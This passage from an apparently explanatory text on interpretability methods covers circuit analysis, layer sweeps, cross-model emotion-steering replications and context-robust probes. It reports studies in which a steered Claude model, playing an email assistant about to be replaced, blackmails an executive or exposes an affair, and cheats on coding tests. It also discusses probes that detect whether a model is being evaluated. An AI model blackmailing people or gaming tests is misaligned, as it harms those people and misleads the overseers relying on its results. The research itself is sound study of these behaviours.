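- ten neurons in layers 1–12, at the subject, which are highly active for plural nouns;
- one attention head in layer 13, which carries number to the end of the prompt;
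- eight neurons in layers 14 and 15, some of which promote the correct verb form while others oppose it.

Yao and colleagues used path blocking to match neurons to heads. They also found that a single direction could represent number at each layer, but that this direction changed with depth as MLPs added more information.

The gap G between the log probabilities of the two verbs averaged 3.48 for the original sentences. Setting the whole circuit to its average activity reduced G to 0.76. Copying in the circuit's activity from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved G to −2.29, whereas a complete reversal would have given −3.48.

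necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

The circuit therefore leaves 22% of the effect unexplained on the first measure and 17% on the second. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, the unexplained shares were 27% and 18%. Most of the unexplained effect lies outside the studied route, since intervening on the head and every MLP neuron at the relevant positions and layers still left 17% and 12%. Another head in layer 15 and some neurons at the preposition also carry grammatical number. The circuit also failed when an adverb followed the phrase.

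These percentages measure the effect on the verb, not how much of the computation researchers understand. Yao and colleagues left out the layer 0 MLP because ablating it damaged the model generally, and they suspect that it constructs the number feature. The circuit also doesn't explain how the head picks out "key" rather than "cabinet".

Within the head, they used DAS to find one direction that carries number. Patching this direction gave a sufficiency of 71%, close to the 68% for the whole head, and patching the rest of the head's output had almost no effect. DAS can find hidden pathways, but this direction passes the comparison with the whole activation that the MLP direction in GPT-2 failed.

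### When one layer is enough

An effect at one layer is enough for a claim about control at a stated operating point. It can also support a claim of mediation at that layer, such as that patching the calm reading at layer 20 accounts for 3 points of a 5-point effect. It can't show where the model forms the concept or which components use it.

A null result at one layer is much weaker evidence. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering happiness at one layer changed the readings at that layer, but the effect faded within a few layers, possibly through self-repair. When a range of layers was steered, the effect reached the output. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's answer to one question influences its next answer. Patching a direction at one layer carried between 13% and 87% of the influence, depending on the model. Ablating a shared direction across a band of layers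 left 6% of the influence on average, while ablating a random direction left 99–100%.

Researchers should report the full layer sweep even when their main claim concerns one layer. The best of many layers looks good partly by luck, and the sweep shows whether the conclusion depends on that layer. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses a default layer at about the same relative depth in three models. A later sweep showed that steering at the default layer was 18–47% less selective than at the best layer, so the main results didn't depend on choosing the best layer.

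How the effect varies across layers is also evidence. Steering at layer 25 differs from steering at layer 26 only in that one more layer processes the change, so the effects should usually be similar. In the owl experiment, the effect peaked at 98.3% at layer 26 and was 80.0% and 51.0% at the neighbouring layers, while random directions stayed below 4% at every layer. An effect at one layer but not at the layers on either side would need an explanation, such as a component that reads the direction at exactly that layer. Without such an explanation, it would more likely be due to chance or a poor direction at the neighbouring layers.

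Readers can interpret a layer sweep only if it reports the intervention strength relative to the activation norm, the token positions, and whether the researchers fitted a new direction at each layer. The sweep also needs random controls and a measure of coherence at every layer, because the effect of a random intervention and the risk of incoherent text change with depth.

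## Should the effect appear in other model sizes and families?

A layer sweep tests only one trained network. Whether the effect should appear in other networks depends on what the researchers claim. If they claim that adding the calm direction makes blackmail rarer in Claude Sonnet 4.5, no experiment on Llama or Qwen can refute them. But if they claim that calm features restrain misconduct in language models generally, a study of Claude tests only one of the models their claim covers.

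Researchers can easily overgeneralize from one model to language models as a whole. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotion concepts only in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they conclude that "large language models form robust, functionally important representations of emotion concepts". Other researchers have since tried to repeat parts of the study in open models.

### What should match and what need not

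Two models that start training from different random weights have no reason to use the same coordinates for calm. Suppose each has a stream with only two dimensions:

| | Happy | Sad | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Model B | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Model B's directions are model A's rotated by a quarter turn. Within each model, happy and calm have a cosine of 0.6, and happy and sad have a cosine of −1. Comparing the two models' happy directions directly would miss this shared structure, because their cosine is 0.

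*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* compares directions for six emotions in models that handle both images and text. The matching directions in Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL had cosines near zero. The paper then fits a rotation to five of the emotions and uses it to predict the sixth. The predicted and actual directions had an average cosine of 0.31, while random directions gave about zero. The match is far from perfect, but it is unlikely to arise by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

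They also fitted a mapping between the models using ordinary photographs, without the emotion directions or their labels. The mapped directions still changed how the second model interpreted faces. Directions averaged over three models worked in two sizes of Gemma-3, which they had left out of the average.

Layer numbers need not match across models either. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) examines valence, the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. In Gemma-4-E4B, the valence structure was clearest at layer 16 and then faded. In Apertus-8B, it built up gradually and settled around layer 20.

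For a general claim about calm, the direction should also have the same causal role in each model. If adding the calm direction makes one model less likely to cheat, it should not make another more likely to cheat under comparable conditions. The size of the effect can differ, because the same intervention changes a model's answer probabilities less when one answer is already nearly certain.

### Does steering work better in larger models?

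Comparing the size of an effect across models requires the interventions to be on the same scale. Wu and colleagues show how the comparison can mislead otherwise, in an audit of 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first steered five Qwen3 models with a common method, adding the raw difference of means at a fixed layer and strength. They measured the effect by the probability of the concept's first token. It grew steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which made it look as if steerability emerged with size.

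Raw units distort this comparison, because the same setting of α = 1 gives a push of anywhere from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length in the Qwen3 models. Suppose two models are equally sensitive, and a concept's score rises by 10 points for a push as long as the activation and in proportion for shorter pushes. At the two ends of the range, the measured effects would be

10 × 0.12 = 1.2

10 × 0.27 = 2.7

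The second model would look more than twice as steerable. But the relative length of the push rose and fell irregularly with model size, so units alone don't explain a steady rise. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to raw units, a fixed operating point and the first-token measure combined.

They repeated the test with strength as a fraction of the activation norm and with 24 concepts in pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo. The effect was now the change in

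log p(words for the target) − log p(words for the control)

on neutral prompts. They chose the layer and strength on some concepts and scored the rest. A concept passed if its direction favoured its own words, its partner's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither. The table compares the results with an earlier test at a hand-picked setting, two thirds of the way through the model with a push as long as the activation.

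| Qwen3 size | Passed, hand-picked setting | Passed, held-out selection | Effect, held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

With the hand-picked setting, steering would have appeared to usually fail in larger models, the opposite of the first result. That test used fewer concepts, so the two pass rates are not strictly comparable. With held-out selection, steering worked at every size, and the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval: −0.11 to 0.73).

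Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about 4.5 doublings, so the interval is consistent with anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3 over that range, compared with an average effect of about 12. Wu and colleagues report that they detected no trend, though one could still exist. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

Even this interval is too narrow for a claim about model size in general. Wu and colleagues computed it by resampling the concepts, so it shows how the slope might change with other concepts in the same five models, but not with other training runs. The effect fell from 17.2 to 6.9 between two neighbouring sizes. An ordinary straight-line fit to the five effects in the table, which treats the models as the sample, gives nearly the same slope but an interval of roughly −3.7 to 4.3.

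Wu and colleagues also say that correcting any one of the three choices removes the apparent trend. Their breakdown compares raw with normalised units and fixed with held-out settings, but it uses the corrected output measure throughout, so it supports the claim only for that measure. With raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was 0.22 (interval −0.02 to 0.62). The interval only just includes zero, so "removes" here means that the trend is no longer statistically significant.

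Differences between families were much larger than any trend with size. Among models with about 4 billion parameters, the effect was 29.4 in Phi-3.5-mini and 6.9 in Qwen3-4B. Among those with 8 or 9 billion, it ranged from 7.0 in Ministral-8B to 21.0 in Gemma-2-9B. Some of these models were instruction-tuned and others weren't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Steering still worked in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, though Wu and colleagues tested fewer settings on those models.

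A consistent effect in this test could still be shallow. All five Qwen3 models in the table did best at about 80% of their depth, the latest of the three layers searched. Many of the example sentences named the concept, and the score counted closely related words. Pushing a late layer towards "Paris" may therefore make words related to Paris more likely directly, without later layers using the concept of Paris. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving the name out of the examples and using a test that doesn't depend on particular words.

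The audit's most consistent result came from linear probes, without any steering. In all 17 models, a probe could recover the latitude and longitude of cities, explaining 43% to 68% of the variation. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found in Pythia-160M that much of this information can already be in the vectors for the place names. Models trained on similar text can give similar results because of that text, so consistency across the 17 models doesn't remove the need for a computational null.

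### The emotion study in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues tested both what a model says it prefers and what it does. For the preference test, they wrote 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people. They had Claude choose between the two activities in every possible pair and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They also measured Claude's activation along each of the 171 emotion directions as it read each activity. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with an activity's rating at r = 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" direction at r = −0.74.

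They then added emotion directions to the tokens of half the activities, at half the average activation norm across several middle layers, and left the other half unsteered. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after a rise of 212 points and about 15% after a fall of 303.

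Among the 35 steered emotions, those whose readings correlated with higher ratings also tended to raise ratings when added (r = 0.85). This is better evidence than a steering effect alone because it connects the intervention with what happens on unsteered text. But these are not 35 independent tests, since how well an emotion's reading predicted preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion was (r = 0.76). Many of the directions may therefore work through a shared valence axis.

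Another possible explanation is that Claude rated some activities higher because the steering was so strong that it no longer recognised what they were. When the researchers asked Claude to describe the fraud activity while steering with "blissful" at the same strength, it wrote about making someone's day brighter. At a strength of 0.3 it still mentioned fraud but called it delightful, so a preference test at that strength would be more informative.

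The behavioural tests used much smaller pushes. In one, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write code to pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. Cheating to pass such tests is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. The table gives results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task.

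| Steering, as a fraction of the norm | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Desperate, +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Desperate, −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, +0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, −0.05 | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% to 70% as the strength of steering toward "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Steering toward "calm" over the same range reduced it from about 65% to 10%. In another test, steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher.

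Several results are evidence that steering did not just disturb the model in general. The calm and desperate directions had opposite effects on blackmail, and each effect reversed when the direction's sign was reversed. The happy and sad directions both reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend simply on whether the emotion was pleasant. When the researchers steered Claude and asked what had just happened, it didn't describe events from the stories used to make the directions. In prompts that differed only in a user's stated dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell as the dose increased to a dangerous level.

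Adding anger at low strength raised the blackmail rate, but at +0.1 Claude exposed the affair to the whole company. Strongly subtracting calm often had the same result. The scoring didn't count this as blackmail, so the blackmail rate can fall while conduct gets worse. The tests used an unreleased earlier version of the model because, according to Sofroniew and colleagues, the released version rarely blackmails.

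The researchers state that emotion directions are only one of many influences on such behaviour, and that the directions probably reflect some incidental features of the story dataset. The readings mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no direction that tracks a character's emotion throughout a conversation. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

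The study describes the emotional behaviour as "mediated by" the emotion representations, which is a stronger claim than its tests establish. They support readability and control, because the readings predict behaviour and steering changes it. Subtracting desperation does not count as ablation. A mediation test would take the desperate reading from a prompt that often leads to blackmail and patch it into a matched prompt that rarely does.

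### The same protocol in Llama 3.1 8B

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the same model. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, with 171 emotions, 205,200 stories and the same 64 activities. The correlations between readings and preferences were similar to those in Claude. The correlation with an activity's rating was 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile".

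When used for steering, however, only three of the 35 emotions moved ratings in the expected direction. "Content" lowered the average rating by 4.6 points and "hostile" raised it by 0.7. Across all 35, the correlation between an emotion's reading and its steering effect was −0.962, compared with +0.85 for Claude. Hong counts 9 of 11 criteria as passed, although the summary table lists ten. The extra pass is for the size of this correlation, regardless of its sign.

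A correlation of −0.962 is weaker evidence of a causal structure than it sounds, because it doesn't measure the size of the effects. A fall of 4.6 points lowers the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 49.3%. Hong also steered with the 35 emotions that had the strongest correlations with preference. Leaving out emotions near the middle makes a high correlation easier to get, because a small difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions can then produce one.

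Hong attributes the small effects to Llama's weaker preferences, with a range of ratings 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. But that figure compares average ratings for Llama's activity categories with ratings for Claude's individual activities. The ratings of Llama's individual activities ran from about 400 to 1,600, a range roughly half as wide as Claude's, which can't account for an effect 46 times smaller.

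The choice of layer is a more likely reason. In Claude, steering affected preferences strongly only in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues steered several of those layers, whereas Hong steered a single layer about two thirds of the way through Llama. The original description did not specify some of these details, and a sweep over layers would show whether the choice matters.

Hong attributes the reversed sign to positive emotions making Llama favour helpful activities more and reject unsafe ones more firmly. Twelve of the 32 steered activities were aversive, misaligned or unsafe, so their losses could outweigh the gains in the others. In an earlier trial without the misaligned and unsafe categories, "grateful" raised the average by 0.5 points, but in the full version it lowered it by 4.5. If this explanation is right, positive emotions play a different causal role in Llama, which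 the average doesn't show. They would strengthen Llama's existing preferences, whereas in Claude they make activities more attractive overall.

### Nine small models

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. In every model, adding an emotion direction raised the reading along it, by anything from 16 to 7,591. This result is partly automatic. If v is a direction of length one, then

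v·(h + αv) = v·h + α

so the reading rises by α at the point of the intervention whatever v represents. Jeong set α to a fraction of the activation norm, so models with larger activations also received larger pushes. The raw changes therefore can't rank the models by how strongly they represent emotions, for the same reason that raw units misled the first test in the audit.

The generated text is better evidence. A separate emotion classifier found the expected change in 37 of 40 pairs of texts. In GPT-2, doubling the strength of the push toward calm from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041. Stronger pushes broke some models. At 0.05, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B's text (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) rose from about 15 to 1,870.

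Jeong also reports that happy and sad never pointed in opposite directions in small models, and suggests that these models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence. A difference in method offers a simpler explanation. Jeong subtracted the activations for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions. Suppose that, measured from neutral text, happy is (1, 3) and sad is (−1, 3), where the second coordinate records only that the text is emotional:

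cosine = (1 × (−1) + 3 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

The vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting their average, (0, 3), leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which have a cosine of −1. Directions measured from their average always sum to zero, so some pairs must have negative cosines. Jeong's result therefore doesn't show that small models organise emotions differently.

### Which parts of the study have other models confirmed?

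Experiments called "replications" have measured quite different things. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), which predates the Claude study, trained an intervention to change how three models classified the emotion in a text. The intervention reached over 80% accuracy for most emotions, and Llama-3.1-8B was the most steerable model in more settings than either of the others. Emotion steering can therefore work in Llama-3.1-8B, where Hong found almost no effect on preferences, at least with a different method and outcome.

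| Study | Models | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stated preferences, blackmail, reward hacking, sycophancy | Large changes |
| Hong | Llama 3.1 8B | Stated preferences | Tiny changes, mostly reversed |
| Jeong | Nine small models | Emotional tone of text | Expected change in 37 of 40 pairs |
| *Emotions Where Art Thou* | Three models | Classification of emotion | Usually above 80% accuracy |
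| *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* | Three model families, then Gemma-3 | Emotion the model reads in a face | Changed as intended |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Apertus-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | Internal activations only | Valence structure recovered |

The geometry of the emotions has the widest support. The main axis of variation correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81 in Claude, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports correlations with valence of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. But this is also the easiest result to reproduce. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that even a simple model of word meanings might show a similar structure.

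*World Properties without World Models* (2026) used static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. Averaging these vectors over a story was enough to identify its emotion, even for new topics and for stories that never named the emotion. For example, if a man has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest, the words in his story are enough to show that he is desperate. Being able to read the same emotions from ten more language models would therefore add little evidence that any of them uses emotion concepts.

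There is also fairly broad evidence that emotion directions can change emotional wording or judgements. But none of the other studies in the table tested blackmail or reward hacking, so they don't show whether desperation drives misconduct outside Claude.

### What does a failed replication show?

If adding a "desperate" direction to a small model doesn't lead it to blackmail anyone, the model may be unable to infer that the affair gives it leverage. In that case, no emotion could produce blackmail. An informative test needs a model that sometimes blackmails without steering, so that steering can raise or lower the rate. It also needs a positive control, such as showing that the same steering makes the model's stories sound desperate.

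If the model passes both checks and steering still has no effect across a range of layers and strengths, the result counts against a claim about all language models. It doesn't affect the claim about Claude or explain why the two models differ. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ in training data, safety training and probably greatly in size. Any of these differences, or the remaining differences in method, could explain the reversed steering.

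Comparing a model before and after its later training can isolate one of these factors. When Sofroniew and colleagues did this for Claude, the emotion readings stayed similar, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Preferences also stayed similar, except that the preference for misaligned and unsafe activities was lower after training. Hong suspects that safety training caused the reversal in Llama. Steering the version of Llama without that training would test this, because a reversed sign there too would rule out safety training as the cause.

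The effect of model size is harder to isolate because even the Qwen3 models are separate training runs, as Wu and colleagues point out. A cleaner test would train several sizes on the same text in the same order, as EleutherAI did for the Pythia models, and repeat each size with different random seeds. The differences between seeds would then show how large a difference between sizes must be to exceed chance variation.

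For a general claim, the choice of models matters as much as their number. Models in a family share much of their design and training, so 17 models from five families are not 17 independent cases. Hong first tried a smaller version of the protocol on several models and picked Llama 3.1 8B because it gave the best results and was the only one that could be steered successfully in both directions. Choosing the best performer is a sensible way to find a model to study, but it overstates how often the effect appears. Researchers can get a fairer estimate by settling the procedure on some models and then testing it on families not used to develop it, as the vision-language study did with Gemma-3.

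## Does the feature keep its role on new kinds of text?

Even within a single model, a result can also fail to hold on new kinds of text. If researchers find a calm direction in short stories and confirm it on more short stories, they still don't know whether it plays the same role in emails, recipes or Spanish text. A claim about how a model produces calm replies usually covers more kinds of text than the researchers studied, so they have to test it on more kinds.

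### New examples and new kinds of text

Held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples and share their template, topics and language. Testing on them shows whether a result depended on particular sentences. It can't distinguish a concept from something that always accompanies it in that source, because the two also occur together in the held-out examples.

Suppose every calm text in a dataset has short sentences and every agitated text has long ones. Let the first coordinate of an activation h represent calm and the second represent shortness. Calm texts have h = (1, 2) and agitated texts have h = (0, 0), so the difference of means is d = (1, 2). The dot product d·h is 5 for calm texts and 0 for agitated ones, and a cut-off of 2.5 separates them. The table adds two kinds of text that the dataset lacks.

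| Text | Activation | d·h | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, short sentences | (1, 2) | 5 | Calm |
| Agitated, long sentences | (0, 0) | 0 | Agitated |
| Calm, long sentences | (1, 0) | 1 | Agitated |
| Agitated, short sentences | (0, 2) | 4 | Calm |

Adding a million more examples of the first two kinds would leave accuracy at 100% on those kinds and zero on the last two. Steering along d is also ambiguous, because it raises both calm and shortness. If the researcher uses equal numbers of all four kinds of text, the means become (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their difference is (1, 0), which represents only calm.

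In real models, the kind of text can affect a steering vector far more than the choice of examples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. With 200 or more training examples, vectors from different samples were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. When the examples stayed the same but the prompt format changed, for instance by adding an instruction, the cosine similarity was between 0.07 and 0.86.

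### A probe for tests that detected their layout

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from users' chat messages, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, such as four lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied purpose and layout separately in texts given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model rewrote ordinary chat requests in benchmark format, and the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning test served as test items without that format. The table shows the share of each kind of text that a layer-24 probe classified as a test.

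| Probe trained on | Benchmark questions | Test dialogues | Ordinary chat | Chat in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chat | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the layout. It classified almost none of the chat requests as tests when they were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the layout.

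Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four kinds learned the underlying concept. The evidence for this is weaker, because the probe was evaluated on examples from the same four sources it was trained on. It could have learned to tell the sources apart, and nothing in the first line of a dialogue obviously marks it as part of a test. When given 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks that were new to it, the probe classified none as tests. This result doesn't support the claim that it learned a general concept of being tested, though a harmful request may give the model no sign that it belongs to a benchmark.

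The same problem affects labels written from the texts that most activate a feature. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a neuron whose top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out an object. The neurons the team examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

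Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ in kind between datasets. They describe a global concept as one that becomes more common along a direction from any starting point, while a dataset-level concept does so only within one dataset's region. Random directions showed patterns in 82% of cases, about as often as neurons (80%), so a convincing pattern in one dataset is weak evidence of a global concept.

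### Which conditions have to stay the same?

Transportability is the question of when a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, one can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

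effect in New York = Σ over ages (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of that age in New York)

Suppose steering towards calm raises a reply's rating by 4 points on short requests and by 1 point on long ones. If 80% of the requests in the study are short, the average effect is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 points. In a setting where only 20% are short, it should be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 points. The smaller effect would not count against the original finding, because only the mix of requests differs.

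The results must be grouped by the right variable. If the trial records language skill instead of age, the same data can arise because New Yorkers are older, in which case the results need adjusting, or because they are the same age but learned the language earlier, in which case the results carry over unchanged. Telling which is true requires knowledge of the causes. Topic labels and dataset names can likewise be stand-ins for whatever changes the effect of steering. The formula also fails for variables that the treatment itself changes, so a researcher can't use it to group results by the length of the steered reply.

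A feature doesn't automatically keep its role on new kinds of text, even though the model's weights don't change. In the example with three ReLU units, the same push worked through different routes on different inputs. For a calm direction to keep its role, it must still represent calm in the new texts, the components that use it must still use it, and other influences must not cancel its effect.

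Experiments are easier to repeat on a model than in a city, because researchers can usually run them again on the new texts. Transport assumptions therefore matter most for texts they can't yet sample. Joshi and colleagues ask whether formal criteria could predict, before someone edits a model's knowledge, which prompts the edit will work on.

### Why steering works on some texts and backfires on others

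Early steering studies mostly reported average effects on texts like those used to build the vector. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each input, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models. For several behaviours, steering pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the inputs.

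Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets, steering worked better when the desired answer was option A, and in others when it was option B. This happened even though the desired answer was equally often A and B in the questions used to build the vectors.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to remain so, with rank correlations of 0.891 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.694 for Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. These correlations only measure whether the behaviours kept the same order, and the effects themselves were smaller on average. The change in the prompts was also fairly mild, since the multiple-choice format stayed the same. Vectors tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, which is a problem for anyone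 who wants to steer a model towards something it rarely does.

Braun and colleagues later linked the failures to the geometry of the training activations. Each training question gives a difference between the activations for the two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two questions give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with either. In datasets where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and less often had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering also worked better where the activations for the two answers overlapped less along the vector. The share of inputs with the opposite effect ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets and was about a third overall.

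Braun's longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes the unreliability to behaviours whose representation is too complicated for one linear direction to capture. The scattered differences fit this explanation, but they also fit Tan and colleagues' suggestion that some datasets mix several behaviours under one name. Sorting the questions into subtypes would help to decide between the two explanations. If the differences agree well within each subtype, several simple directions are more likely than one complicated representation.

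### CARE: a shared direction and a part for each context

A direction can fail to transfer for two reasons. It may have picked up a spurious correlation, as the calm direction did with short sentences, or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, designed a method called Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE) to deal with both. Each training example needs a concept label and a context label, such as the type of sentence. For an activation h in context z, CARE predicts

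p(concept) = sigmoid(w₀·h + w_z·h + b)

Each context z has its own direction w_z, at right angles to the shared direction w₀, and both have length one. Suppose w₀ is (1, 0), and w_z is (0, 1) for emails and (0, −1) for recipes. Before adding b, the activation (2, 1) then gives a total of 2 + 1 = 3 in an email and 2 − 1 = 1 in a recipe. Training fits both directions together and can add a penalty if w₀ predicts better in some contexts than in others. For a new text, one can use w₀ alone or, if the context is known, add that context's w_z.

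In the test on grammatical number, 95% of singular subjects in training were simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of plural subjects had a relative clause, as in "The grandfathers that the father visits". The other 5% were exceptions to this pattern. The team tested the directions on new sentences with 5%, 50% and 95% exceptions. The pattern held at 5%, disappeared at 50% and was reversed at 95%.

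They also intervened on each direction to change the verb. They divided the probability of the original verb form by that of the opposite form and averaged this ratio on a log scale. A value below 1 means the opposite form became more likely than the original. Each cell in the table gives the results for 5%, 50% and 95% exceptions, all at layer 10.

| Model | Direction | Accuracy (%) | Verb ratio after intervention |
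|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Difference of means | 93.3 / 50.0 / 6.0 | 1.68 / 0.72 / 0.31 |
| GPT-2 | CARE, shared | 99.4 / 90.9 / 84.5 | 7.00 / 8.91 / 11.2 |
| GPT-2 | CARE, shared + context | 99.7 / 92.0 / 85.9 | 1.90 / 2.22 / 3.71 |
| Ministral-3B | Difference of means | 93.3 / 50.0 / 6.0 | 11.5 / 2.01 / 0.27 |
| Ministral-3B | CARE, shared | 99.0 / 89.7 / 79.4 | 0.33 / 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Ministral-3B | CARE, shared + context | 93.3 / 50.0 / 6.1 | 0.31 / 0.37 / 0.48 |

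A classifier that used only the sentence type and ignored number would score about 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference of means behaves almost exactly like this classifier. CARE can do better because it compares singular and plural subjects within each sentence type, where the type can't distinguish them. But it has few examples to learn from, since only about 30 of the 600 training sentences are exceptions to the usual pairing of sentence type and number.

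Adding the part specific to the context can bring back the spurious correlation. In Ministral-3B, adding this part lowered accuracy to that of the difference of means. This is probably because "singular" is the right answer for 95% of simple phrases, so the part for simple phrases can do well in training by always favouring "singular".

The interventions give a different ranking. In GPT-2, the difference of means misclassified 94% of the sentences in the reversed test, yet changing it made the opposite verb form more likely. A mixed direction can still affect the output this way because it contains some of the concept. In the calm example, adding (1, 2) raises calm, and if later layers don't use sentence length, the extra shortness doesn't affect the output. A successful intervention on new texts is therefore not enough to confirm a label.

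The three difference-of-means ratios for GPT-2 also illustrate the transport formula. Only the mix of sentences changes between the tests, so on a log scale the middle result should lie halfway between the other two. The formula predicts √(1.68 × 0.31) = 0.72, which matches the measured value.

For toxicity, the contexts were the groups described in the statements. In training, 65% of the statements were about LGBTQ people and 5% about each of seven other groups. In tests where each of the other groups in turn was the majority, the shared direction in Ministral-3B averaged 79.0% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for the difference of means. In GPT-2, the difference of means gave the strongest interventions in every toxicity test. On five groups absent from training, such as Muslims and Native Americans, the shared direction was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 comparisons.

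One of CARE's two versions was significantly more accurate than every other method in 28 of the 30 combinations of model, layer and test, which included a third task on harmful requests. One of them also gave the strongest intervention in 19 combinations, and the difference of means gave the strongest in the other 11. These counts use whichever version did better in each case, so someone who has to choose a version before seeing the new texts should expect somewhat worse results, especially given the collapse in Ministral-3B.

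CARE can only remove companions that the context labels help expose. If calm texts have short sentences in emails, recipes and stories alike, the shared direction can include shortness, and comparing those contexts won't reveal it.

### When a general direction exists but a probe misses it

The CARE results also show that failed transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks a general direction. On the reversed test in GPT-2, ordinary logistic regression scored 19.2%, and three methods designed to find a single stable direction scored between 13% and 22%. They all missed the shared direction, which is also a single direction and scored 84.5%.

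In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found the same with truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on one of five types of true and false statement, such as definitions or facts from fiction, worked well on the other types, but did little better than chance when the model gave a wrong answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets worked on all of them, so a general direction existed that the narrower probes had not found.

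To measure how alike two probes are, Ying and colleagues give more weight to the directions along which the test activations vary:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

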